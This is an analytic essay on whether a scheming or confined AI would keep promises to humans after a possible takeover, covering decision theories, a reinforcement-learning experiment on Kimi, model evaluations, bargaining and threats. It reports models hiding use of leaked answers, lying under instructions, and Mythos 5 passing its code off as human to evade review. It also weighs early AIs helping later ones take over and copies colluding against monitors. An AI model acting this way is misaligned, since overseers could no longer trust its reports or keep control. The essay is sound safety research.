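Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed Agency*, studied agents that try to get the highest score from an overseer. If the overseer scores each action by its expected value, the agent's behaviour depends on both the decision theory it uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. A CDT agent whose overseer favoured promise-keeping could therefore keep its promises for as long as it cared about the score. After a takeover, nobody would be scoring the agent, and only its own decision theory would guide it.

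### Training a model against its own copies

Language models learn by a somewhat different method, but an experiment with Kimi K2.6 found a similar pull towards CDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the model on 32 stories in which it faces a copy of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or cut it. Each gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, that stallholder gets 2 and the other loses 1.

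The researchers sampled 16 answers to each story, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and made the above-average answers more likely. Suppose the model holds in eight answers and slashes in the other eight. Each hold is scored against seven other holds and eight slashes, and gets (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each slash is scored against eight holds and seven other slashes, and gets 16/15, or about 1.07. The average is 0.5, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to slashing, even though the model would do better if it held in all 16 answers.

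The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On a separate set of questions, a net 32 percent of the answers that had fitted only evidential decision theory (EDT) switched to fitting only CDT. The model also agreed in 18 of 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin, up from none of 20 before training.

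Training on deals could go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers simulate the boxed AI's deal, release the model only if most of its sampled answers keep the promise, and score each answer by the share of resources it ends up with. If 12 of 16 answers keep the promise, those 12 score 0.5 and the four that break it score 1, for an average of 0.625. Training reinforces the answers that score above average, so cheating becomes more common until the developers stop releasing the model. Every answer then scores 0, which leaves training no differences in score to learn from. The developers could instead deduct points for cheating, but they won't be able to punish the AI like this after a takeover.

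The experiment shows only that the effect is possible. The researchers designed it to make the effect easy to find, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their products on dilemmas so similar to the twins' dilemma. In more varied training with several agents, the effect may be weaker and noisier, although there could be far more of that training. Developers might also override it easily. The change in Kimi's stated opinion also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong, where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the twins' dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training.

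### Current models' leanings

More advanced models have mostly leaned away from CDT, which suggests that training has not already pushed models strongly towards it. Most of the evidence comes from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, the great majority written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test competence and have right answers, and random guessing would score 40 percent. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box.

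Some of the questions are subtle. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one about Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and wonders whether to wear a sleep mask. An EDT agent would have a reason to wear one, because without it the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, and a good predictor would foresee this and leave the million out.

The first results date from December 2024. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem if they understood decision theory better or scored higher on two general measures of ability. In June 2025, another writer gave the problem to the models available then, and all of them took one box.

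Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 repeated the 2024 study on newer models and found the same pattern. Both competence and agreement with EDT also rose when a model did more computation before answering. This may be because careful thought leads models away from CDT, or because extra time lets them recall more of the online writing that favours one-boxing. The system card also cites Alex Mallen's contrary argument that reinforcement learning may favour CDT because it selects actions that cause high reward.

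But a leaning towards EDT wouldn't make the boxed AI keep its promise, because an EDT agent that knows it is free keeps everything too. The AI would need something like functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT), and most of the DTBench questions can't distinguish these from EDT. Anthropic therefore looked at what Mythos 5 wrote while working on the questions. At the highest setting for computation, the model mentioned FDT in most of its answers. In 102 of them it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend:

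| What Mythos 5 concluded | Answers | Sided with FDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | 10 |

In one example, an agent receives a letter from a perfect predictor asking for $100 million. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million, and the predictor sends the letter only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. Under EDT the agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Under FDT it refuses, because agents that pay have just as many scandals as agents that refuse, and also lose $100 million whenever there is no scandal. Mythos 5 gave the FDT answer.

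Other models express the same preference when asked directly. The researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their preferred theory 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time. When Kimi rejected CDT, it also mostly favoured theories like FDT and UDT instead.

This is better evidence for promise-keeping than one-boxing alone, but Anthropic had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends on these questions, so the table shows only that Mythos 5's answers matched its own understanding of the theory. Anthropic also says the model may have answered as it did partly because it suspected it was being tested.

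Scores on the attitude questions can mislead as well. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reproduces a question in which an assistant notices that a program will make an AI act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, although someone could give it without accepting CDT.

Emery Cooper set such questions aside and looked at the 17 others on which Opus 4.7's answers didn't fully follow EDT. In Cooper's view, EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the model's departures from EDT. One of the 13 is a disguised version of the smoking lesion, a puzzle in which a single condition causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, so that smoking is a bad sign but does no harm. FDT recommends smoking, and so does EDT if the smoker already knows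 about the craving, because smoking is then no further evidence of the condition. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. Yet *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that the models of early 2026 choose to smoke in the standard version. Models may have learned the usual answers to famous puzzles without always applying the reasoning to unfamiliar situations, such as a real deal with humans.

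### From opinions to conduct

There is some evidence that models act on such considerations. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that language models can become more cooperative when they get signals that another agent is similar to them. One measure of similarity is how often two agents give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Agents that answer at random agree about 34 percent of the time. But humans are unlikely to resemble a very advanced AI closely enough to benefit from this cooperation.

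Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude 3 Opus a way to object to its tasks. Their trial is limited evidence of whether AI systems will keep promises, because Claude did its part immediately and had no later promise to break. A more direct test would give a model something it wanted in return for a promise, then let it break the promise without losing what it had gained.

Tests of honesty are closer to this. Anthropic gave its models problems to solve on its internal systems and made it easy for them to come across leaked answers. In some cases, it had told the models not to use the tools that would reveal those answers. Even when told to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the runs in which it saw one. Claude models nearly always admitted it when asked afterwards. But when the instructions described using leaked answers as cheating, every model became less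 likely to mention that it had used them. If promises work the same way, stressing how wrong it would be to break one might make a model more likely to hide the breach.

The company also tested whether its models would admit to being AI when instructed to play a human. Mythos 5 did so 99 percent of the time in the easier version, where users mostly asked directly, but only 58 percent of the time when the instructions were stronger and the questions were indirect. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged them to be fairly harmless. In these tests, the models had to choose between being honest and following instructions, so the results provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it stood to gain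 from lying. An incident closer to that case occurred during Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5, when the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

A further reason for caution is that a model may not act on reasoning it can state. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it called harmful when asked. A model could likewise explain correctly why the hitchhiker should pay the driver, but not pay when in the hitchhiker's position.

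### An AI that makes itself keep its word

A CDT agent has reason to make itself keep promises before humans assess it, but only if they could tell that it had done so. Self-modification would therefore do little to protect humans who couldn't already tell whether an AI would keep its promises.

*Honorable AI*, by Kaarel, describes a kind of mind that could get around part of this problem. It never lies, it can change itself so that it will later do a particular thing, and it can tell whether the change worked. In the example, humans offer it half the universe for its help and ask whether it agrees. It can only answer with a truthful yes or a truthful no. It prefers the deal to nothing, so it makes itself into a mind that will keep the deal, and then says yes.

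Humans dealing with such a mind would have to establish that it doesn't lie and that it knows itself well. This should be easier than working out directly what it would do in a thousand years, but it is still hard, because a liar would also say yes when asked to promise. Kaarel accepts this and doesn't expect the question to separate honest minds from dishonest ones. The promise is meant to change what an honest mind does afterwards, because most honest minds would be far less generous to humans without it.

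A mind would be easy to exploit if it bound itself to a deal whenever a truthful yes was better for it than a truthful no. Kidnappers could make it promise them half its income for life. Kaarel thinks such a mind should consider which policy it would want others to know it had, and refuse unfair deals even when accepting would be better at the time. Kaarel considers half the universe a fair offer that would pass this test.

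The AI might see the offer as a threat, since under the plan humans would eventually pause its world if it refused, and many honourable people think it is acceptable to lie to someone who is threatening them. Kaarel replies that the humans making the offer would be different people from those whose reckless AI projects had created the danger, and that they would try to treat the AI well if it refused. Whether this would satisfy an AI depends on its ideas about fairness, so the humans would have to check those too.

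### Whether honour is common

Kaarel starts the case for looking for honour by imagining a random creature from a random planet where creatures as intelligent as humans have evolved. It almost certainly won't share human values, which depend on the details of human history and on the particular people alive now, but it might keep its promises. Kaarel believes that some humans would keep a promise like this even to strange aliens, and that some fraction of other planets should have creatures at least as trustworthy as humans.

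Evolved creatures that live together could plausibly come to reason this way, but developers don't make AIs by evolving them together. Kaarel suggests running large simulated evolutions and reading what the resulting creatures write about promises. This would take far more time and understanding than anyone has today, and creatures that guessed someone was looking for honest minds would have a reason to pretend. Training AIs on tests of integrity looks much easier, but Kaarel expects nearly all the resulting AIs to seem honourable and then behave dishonourably in the situation that matters.

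Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even human honour would appear in an AI. They regard it as an accident of human history, because evolution could produce a general dislike of cheating more easily than a finely judged concern for reputation. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, they compare honour to curiosity. Any capable mind will investigate surprising things because this is useful, but it needn't enjoy murder mysteries. Similarly, it will keep promises when that is useful, but it won't feel bound by them otherwise. They point out that the idea of a promise appears in the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, but keeping deals with strangers and foreigners isn't universal. Some people have even chosen death over dishonour, although this seldom improves the chances of passing on their genes.

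This shows that a mind can be intelligent without being honourable, but not that training will fail to make an AI honourable. If evolution produced a simple rule against cheating more easily than a rule for cheating only when it is safe, training might produce the simple rule first too. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which presents keeping one's word as admirable, so training doesn't have to produce the idea from scratch.

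Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if training on examples of kept deals gave an AI a lasting preference about deals, that preference would resemble real promise-keeping only as much as a taste for ice cream resembles a wish to have children. Evolution gave people tastes that once helped them survive and reproduce, and people now satisfy those tastes with things that did not exist when the tastes evolved. Similarly, an AI that liked kept promises might make trillions of trivial promises to its own copies and keep every one, which would take far fewer resources than leaving humans half the universe.

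Their argument is strongest for an AI that can reshape the world to suit its preferences. They concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people and that way of talking still governs much of their behaviour. A learned character could therefore support the kind of deal humans might make with an early schemer, an AI that becomes obsolete before it is very powerful. The boxed AI's character would have to last much longer.

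### Promises that must survive growth

Even a sincere promise by an AI may not bind the much more capable AI that later has to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the later AI to understand its situation better, and it may conclude that the promise was a mistake.

Kaarel is more hopeful, because an AI that improves itself has an easier task than humans who try to build a kind AI. The AI has to preserve something about itself, whereas the humans have to create a stranger that cares about them. The AI can also test changes on copies of itself before adopting them.

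Even so, Kaarel thinks a random person with many quick ways to become more intelligent would probably handle it terribly, and might end up seeing friends and family much as they once saw ants. The same may be true even of most people in the smartest one in ten thousand, if they had no warning or advice. Kaarel believes careful people could manage it, at least for a while, and so Kaarel would look for an AI that was cautious as well as honest.

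The promise might also have to last for more than a million years of the AI's own experience, and a small risk of losing the commitment adds up over that time. If the AI revised itself 100 times, with a 1 percent risk of losing the commitment each time, it would have about a 37 percent chance of still being committed at the end. For a 90 percent chance, the risk at each revision would have to be about 0.1 percent.

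The AI could reduce this risk by changing less. Kaarel thinks that a mind at the top of the human range might be able to take over quite quickly if it could run 100 times faster and copy itself, so the promise could limit how much the AI improves before it finishes the job. Even a simple motive might then last long enough. For example, an AI that believed a god would punish it for breaking its word might keep the promise, provided it didn't have to become so much more capable that it stopped believing.

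A commitment based on decision theory might survive changes in the AI that would destroy one based on honour. Suppose the AI wanted paperclips when it made the promise but wants staples when the promise falls due. If it follows FDT, and the humans' decision to release it depended on what its later self would do, it still has a reason to keep the promise, because without the release it would have no factories to make staples in. But the humans would have had to predict how the AI would act with goals different from those it had when they examined it, and the AI would have to keep using FDT as it changed.

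### What developers may prefer

Developers may not want their models to reason this way. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT may be better at cooperating with one another even without direct contact, which could make it riskier to use such a model to monitor its own copies. It adds that the same inclination might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models. A company that relied on copies of a model to monitor each other could decide that the risk outweighed this benefit, and train the model to favour CDT.

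AI systems might not need much training to reason this way. The researchers who worked with Kimi shifted its stated views in 70 training steps, although they rewarded only its choices in the game, not its opinions about decision theory. They want others to study how to prevent such shifts, so that developers can choose a model's attitudes to decision theory deliberately. A company could use the same methods to encourage FDT, but it would have to check whether the model had learned to act on the theory or only to recommend it.

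How people treat models also affects what the models learn about promises. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they offered it $2,000, which they never meant to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such false promises wrong, even though they don't expect a superintelligence to keep its own promises. If later models are trained on accounts of these offers, they could reasonably conclude that humans don't regard a promise to an AI as binding.

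## Whether such reasoning would favour humans

An AI that reasons in these ways will cooperate with whoever can best advance its goals, and that may not be humans. It might get a better offer from another AI, or refuse the terms that humans propose. It might also keep a promise that meant something different to the humans who accepted it.

### Offers from later AIs

An early schemer can help humans stay in control in return for payment, or help a later AI take over and hope for a reward. Redwood Research thinks the second option is usually worse, because the schemer would be rewarded only if the later AI was misaligned, succeeded, and believed it was rational to reward its helpers.

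Suppose humans have a 70 percent chance of staying in control if the early AI helps them, and a 30 percent chance if it helps the later AI take control instead. Humans offer the early AI 1 percent of future resources, and it thinks they are 60 percent likely to keep their promise. Their offer is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.42 percent of future resources. If the later AI would give the same amount if it felt obliged to, but has only a 5 percent chance of feeling any obligation, its reward is worth 0.7 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.035 percent.

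The later AI is a much stronger rival to humans for the early AI's cooperation if the two AIs might share goals. If the chance that they do is 2 percent, raising the chance of takeover from 30 to 70 percent is worth another 0.8 percent of the future to the early AI. Humans would then have to offer about 2 percent of the future instead of less than 0.1 percent.

Shared goals are plausible, since the early AI shows that this kind of training can produce such goals. Sharing them wouldn't help if they were selfish, because an AI that wants pleasant experiences for itself gains nothing when its successor has them. Developers could also vary the training data between generations to make shared goals less likely.

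According to Redwood Research, humans have a large advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly. However, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that humans today have no authority to commit the distant future's resources, least of all a single AI company. Some AIs that need few resources to be satisfied might also care more about what a future power will do to them than about any present offer. If such an AI expects humans to lose control, it may try to please whoever comes next. A benevolent future could also weaken deals by giving these AIs what they want whether or not they helped.

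Even so, an early AI should find it easier to trust a specific offer from people it can question than an offer it has to imagine.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

An early AI might also cooperate with distant AIs that it will never meet. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent should help others far away because its own choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose. The argument has four steps:

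1. The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, and most of it is too far away for anyone on Earth to affect.
2. It probably contains agents that reason much as this AI does. The AI's choice is then evidence about theirs, as in the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins.
3. Some of these agents have different goals and care about what happens elsewhere. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could each make some of what the other wants, at little cost to its own project.
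4. If the AI helps the others, it has evidence that they are helping it. If it expects to gain more from this than it gives up, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends helping.

The agents don't send each other messages, and nobody enforces their cooperation. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, adds that an agent doesn't need to verify that its partners are cooperating, although it usually would need to in other trades between agents that can't interact.

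Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out when this would be worthwhile for an AI. If there are very many agents, what the AI does in its own part of the universe hardly affects its expected result, so whether compromise is worthwhile depends on its beliefs about the others. Suppose there are two kinds of agents, and each agent that compromises gives up 1 unit of what it wants and produces 3 units of what the other kind wants. If a share b of the agents are of the other kind, compromise is worthwhile when 3b is at least 1 − b, so b must be at least a quarter.

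The gains can shrink quickly when agents doubt that the other kind is common. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two goals, and satisfaction with each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If each kind of agent has the same belief about how common the other is, the best compromise comes out as follows:

| Believed share of agents with the other goal | Resources each agent spends on the other goal | Gain from cooperating |
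|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that an agent's choice is equally good evidence about both kinds of agent. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values. Suppose a paperclip maker's choice changes its expectations about other paperclip makers four times as much as about staple makers. If the two kinds are equally common, it loses 4 units for every 3 it gains by compromising. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks the same probably applies to superintelligences.

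If ECL does work, it could draw early schemers away from humans. Each might help whichever AI was trying to take over in its own world, expecting similar schemers elsewhere to do the same for AIs with its goals. Redwood Research considers this a weak rival to a human offer because the AI would first have to accept controversial and advanced philosophy. It also thinks an early AI's situation differs too much from a mature alien civilisation's for either's choices to be good evidence about the other's.

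A far more capable AI might overcome both obstacles. It would then have reason to treat humans well only if enough of its distant partners wanted it to, or if humans were partners themselves. Treutlein also shows that a compromise among everyone can be unstable, because some participants may do better by cooperating only with one another. Such a group could easily leave out humans who had little to offer.

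### Refusing unfair terms

Even an AI that prefers to deal with humans may reject their terms. Suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide. The humans make one offer, and if the AI refuses, both get nothing. One unit is better than nothing, so an AI that considers only the present choice accepts it. But humans who know this will never offer more than 1. If they know that the AI refuses anything below 50, they do best to offer 50. An AI that chooses its policy as a whole therefore has reason to refuse 1 unit, even though refusing leaves it with nothing.

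A rigid policy wastes a lot when people honestly disagree about fairness. If the humans sincerely believe they deserve 60, the AI could accept their offer of 40 with probability just below 5/6. The humans would then expect slightly less than 50, so they would gain nothing by deliberately asking for too much, and the two sides would still usually reach a deal.

Humans need such a policy too. If they will accept any promise that is better than their best alternative, an AI has no reason to promise anything more than slightly better than that alternative.

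What counts as fair depends on what each side would have without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in game theory, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. If the boxed AI and the humans would both get nothing without a deal, it gives each of them half. But in the earlier case, the AI could expect 60 percent of its goals to be met without leaving the box. The solution then splits only the remaining 40 percent equally, so the AI gets 80 percent and the humans get 20.

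Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, warns that a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off than they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, human wellbeing is

1 − e^(−sx)

where x is the share of resources that humans get and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, both are 1, and wellbeing is about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. But suppose they would lose half their original wellbeing if bargaining failed. They would then prefer any share above 3.8 percent to no agreement. They would accept 5 percent, which gives them a wellbeing of only 0.39.

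An AI might also decide later that it had agreed under duress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that courts release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. An AI could have a similar rule for the same reason that it refuses unfair offers. If it kept promises that people forced it to make, it would give them a reason to use force.

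### Threats and offers

Whether the boxed AI is under duress depends on why humans keep it there. A threat makes the other side worse off if it refuses, which an offer does not, and the person making the threat would have no reason to carry it out except to influence others. Humans who confine a dangerous AI for their own safety would do so even if no promise were possible, so offering to release it in return for a promise is not a threat. If they confined a harmless AI to extract a promise, or threatened to torment it unless it agreed, the AI could reasonably call that duress. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because the AI could reply that humans created it and chose its circumstances.

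Agents that follow functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT) aim to ignore threats, as in the earlier blackmail example, because giving in would invite more. Soares applies this to a plan in which the humans who survive in a few possible futures run many copies of the AI and give each copy a reward of zero if it betrayed humanity. This threat is credible only if the humans would spend their resources on punishing the AI even knowing that it never gives in. People who make the threat only because it might work would stop once they saw that it didn't. Even if the humans were stubborn enough to go on, Soares expects the AI to ignore them, because giving in would reward other agents for making themselves equally stubborn.

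Punishment can still influence an AI in some cases. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a misaligned AI that needs zinc owned by humans. It would gain most by stealing the zinc without being punished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. If humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it go, they will want to punish it once it has happened. The AI can foresee this and will buy the zinc. Even an AI that ignores blackmail could respond this way, because the humans would have their own reasons to punish the theft. But the argument covers only a moderately powerful AI. Once humans would lose more by punishing theft than by letting it go, the AI has no reason to expect punishment.

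In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden argues that humans should avoid threatening AIs altogether and look for trades that benefit both sides.

### Commitment races

If an agent can gain by refusing to give way, it may try to commit itself before the other side does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel first, but if both drivers do this at about the same time, they crash.

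An agent can win such a race even if it doesn't act first, as long as the other side learns of its commitment before making one. Agents that can predict each other may therefore face pressure to commit before thinking much. Kokotajlo compares adopting an updateless policy to making many commitments at once.

Two agents can fight even if each only wants to be fair. Suppose an AI could use all of some resources, but humans could use only half. The Nash solution gives each side half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another respected rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which means two thirds for the AI and one third for the humans. If the AI has committed to fight anyone who denies it two thirds, and the humans have committed to fight anyone who demands more than half, they will fight over a sixth of the resources. In Kokotajlo's own example, the two sides are AIs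 that adopted these rules separately and meet many years later.

Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent AI might not foresee this problem in time, because the incentive to commit early could lead it to do so before it was wise enough. People rarely fight to the end over such things, but an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can by changing its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. A waiting period in which agents could withdraw their commitments might help, though only if the other side kept to it too.

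An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise could also bind itself to a hard bargain, which could make it a worse partner for humans. A confined AI might commit to handing over only 5 percent of what it gains if released. Humans who wanted half would then have to accept 5 percent or keep it confined.

### What the promise means

An AI that accepts fair terms and intends to keep them may still misunderstand what people want, as in Soares's diamond example. Soares doubts that training it on human concepts would prevent this. Developers might label thousands of outcomes good or bad, and mistakenly label some good because they looked better than they were. The AI may then find that the labels fit "what these people would call good" better than "good". If it promised to produce what the labels describe, it will produce things that only look good to people. The same problem arises if people ask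 the AI to make them wiser and then consult them, because it must first know what they mean by "wiser". Humans would also have to check that the promise bound the AI's whole mind, and that no hidden part could later overwrite it.

This argument is considerably weaker now that language models usually understand ordinary requests, including what people leave unsaid, and can ask about ambiguities. An AI trained on human writing would know that a person who asked for diamonds didn't want convincing fakes. Soares's demand for an exact definition now seems too strong for many promises, since people routinely make useful agreements without one.

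An AI can understand what humans meant without being committed to honouring it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents built on language models could make commitments to each other based on their values. It lists as open questions how to turn written norms into something AIs reliably comply with, and how to detect agents that only pretend to have principles.

Human contracts can be vague partly because courts settle disputes about them. After a takeover, the AI would interpret its own promise. An AI that promised to "leave Earth alone" could still cut off the planet's sunlight by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Humans would do better to ask for things that need little interpretation and to discuss difficult cases with the AI beforehand. This should be much easier with a language model than with the alien mind Soares considered, but it helps only if the AI keeps the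 promise as both sides understood it.

### Human honesty towards AIs

AIs also have reason to doubt human promises, because humans control what an AI sees and remembers, and researchers routinely test AIs in invented situations. In the earlier example, an AI has a 1 percent chance of taking over, and humans offer it 4 percent of the future. If nine in ten such offers are tests, the AI has at most a 10 percent chance of receiving its share, so the offer is worth no more than 0.4 percent of the future on average. The AI should refuse if accepting would mean giving up its chance of taking over whether or not the offer is real.

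Finnveden proposes three remedies in the Redwood Research essay. Developers would never deceive AIs about the kinds of situations where they might want to make honest deals. They would choose a string of text and never lie to an AI when that string was present. They would also compensate AIs that had lost out by helping humans, especially if humans had deceived them. Finnveden criticises a past experiment on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour, because researchers offered a model something like a deal and didn't follow through even when it confessed.

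Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated staff could use the honesty tags, and the company would filter them out of users' messages. It would log each use, report on compliance every quarter, and save the weights of deployed models so it could compensate those models later. If a model didn't know about the policy, staff would not be allowed to make it false offers of cooperation.

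The draft allows an exception for models that have to withstand any possible input. Developers could test these models with lies inside the tags, but would first have to train them not to trust the tags. An AI might still suspect that the whole policy was made up. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion in an AI's training data would be hard to fake.

Human honesty could also affect whether an AI considers itself bound by a deal. An AI that kept promises it had made because of a lie would give people a reason to lie to it, so a sensible policy might treat those promises as void. Telling the AI the truth removes this excuse for breaking a promise, but doesn't give it a reason to keep one if it otherwise had none.

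Humans may one day be in the released AI's position. If an early schemer helps them through the dangerous period, they will owe it payment when they no longer need its help and it can't make them pay. Redwood Research suggests ECL might give them a reason to keep their word. If humans broke their promises, their choices would be weaker evidence about the choices of civilisations that keep promises, and those civilisations would have less reason to cooperate with humans.

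Finnveden also suggests in *Implications of ECL* that ECL could give humans reason to care more about what distant aliens and misaligned AIs want. His best guess is that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI affects alien civilisations. If DiGiovanni is right about which agents are correlated, these reasons are much weaker. Humans would still have ordinary reasons, such as conscience, the law and wanting other AIs to trust them.

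### Agreements made before anyone has won

Both sides may be more willing to share the future while neither knows who will control it. Forethought gives the example of the United States and China, each with an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both countries should much prefer an agreement that guarantees them 5,000 each.

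The same calculation works for humans and an AI, but the result depends heavily on the AI's attitude to risk. The table shows the least that each side should accept, assuming humans are as cautious as the countries in the example.

| Chance that the AI wins | Equally cautious AI | AI that values every unit equally | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 9,000 | 2.5 |
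| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 | 1.1 |

If humans and the AI are equally likely to win, humans could hope to get up to half, even from an AI that always wants more. If the AI is 99 percent likely to win, humans can get at most about 100 units. Forethought shows that when both sides are cautious, the total gain from an agreement tends to shrink as they learn more, so they should agree early. The stronger side may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

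The difficulty comes when the uncertainty ends. Suppose the two sides agree to split everything equally and the AI wins. The agreement was valuable to it as insurance, but it now knows that it didn't need any. It can keep all 10,000 units or hand over 5,000. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) or EDT would withdraw if nothing else held it to the agreement.

A UDT agent that won could have reason to pay humans if, had they won, they would have paid it, and only because it would have paid them. This might be easier to arrange than a prediction of the AI's conduct before release, because humans who had won could take as long as they liked, with far better tools, to work out what the AI would have done. If they could do this perfectly, the odds had been even and each winner owed half its winnings, an AI that valued every unit equally would break even by keeping the agreement, and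 a more cautious one would gain. But the AI would have to care about payments in a future that didn't happen and believe that the humans would have checked and paid.

Forethought looks for ways to enforce such agreements without relying on this. The two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could ever win outright, or they could jointly build a third party strong enough to punish cheating. Each could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work between great powers but is more hopeful than not. An AI might be harder to hold to such terms if it could improve itself quickly and in secret.

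Shorter agreements would be less risky to sign, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side had grown stronger by the time of a review would demand better terms, and both sides might start competing for advantage as the review approached.

Forethought also wants independent ways to cancel agreements that were unwise given what people knew when they made them. That would protect humans who gave up too much, but it could also give a victorious AI an excuse to break its promises. The AI, by then far wiser, could claim that it had misjudged the terms when it only regretted having to keep its side of the deal. A judge would have to be able to tell the difference and be strong enough to rule against the AI.
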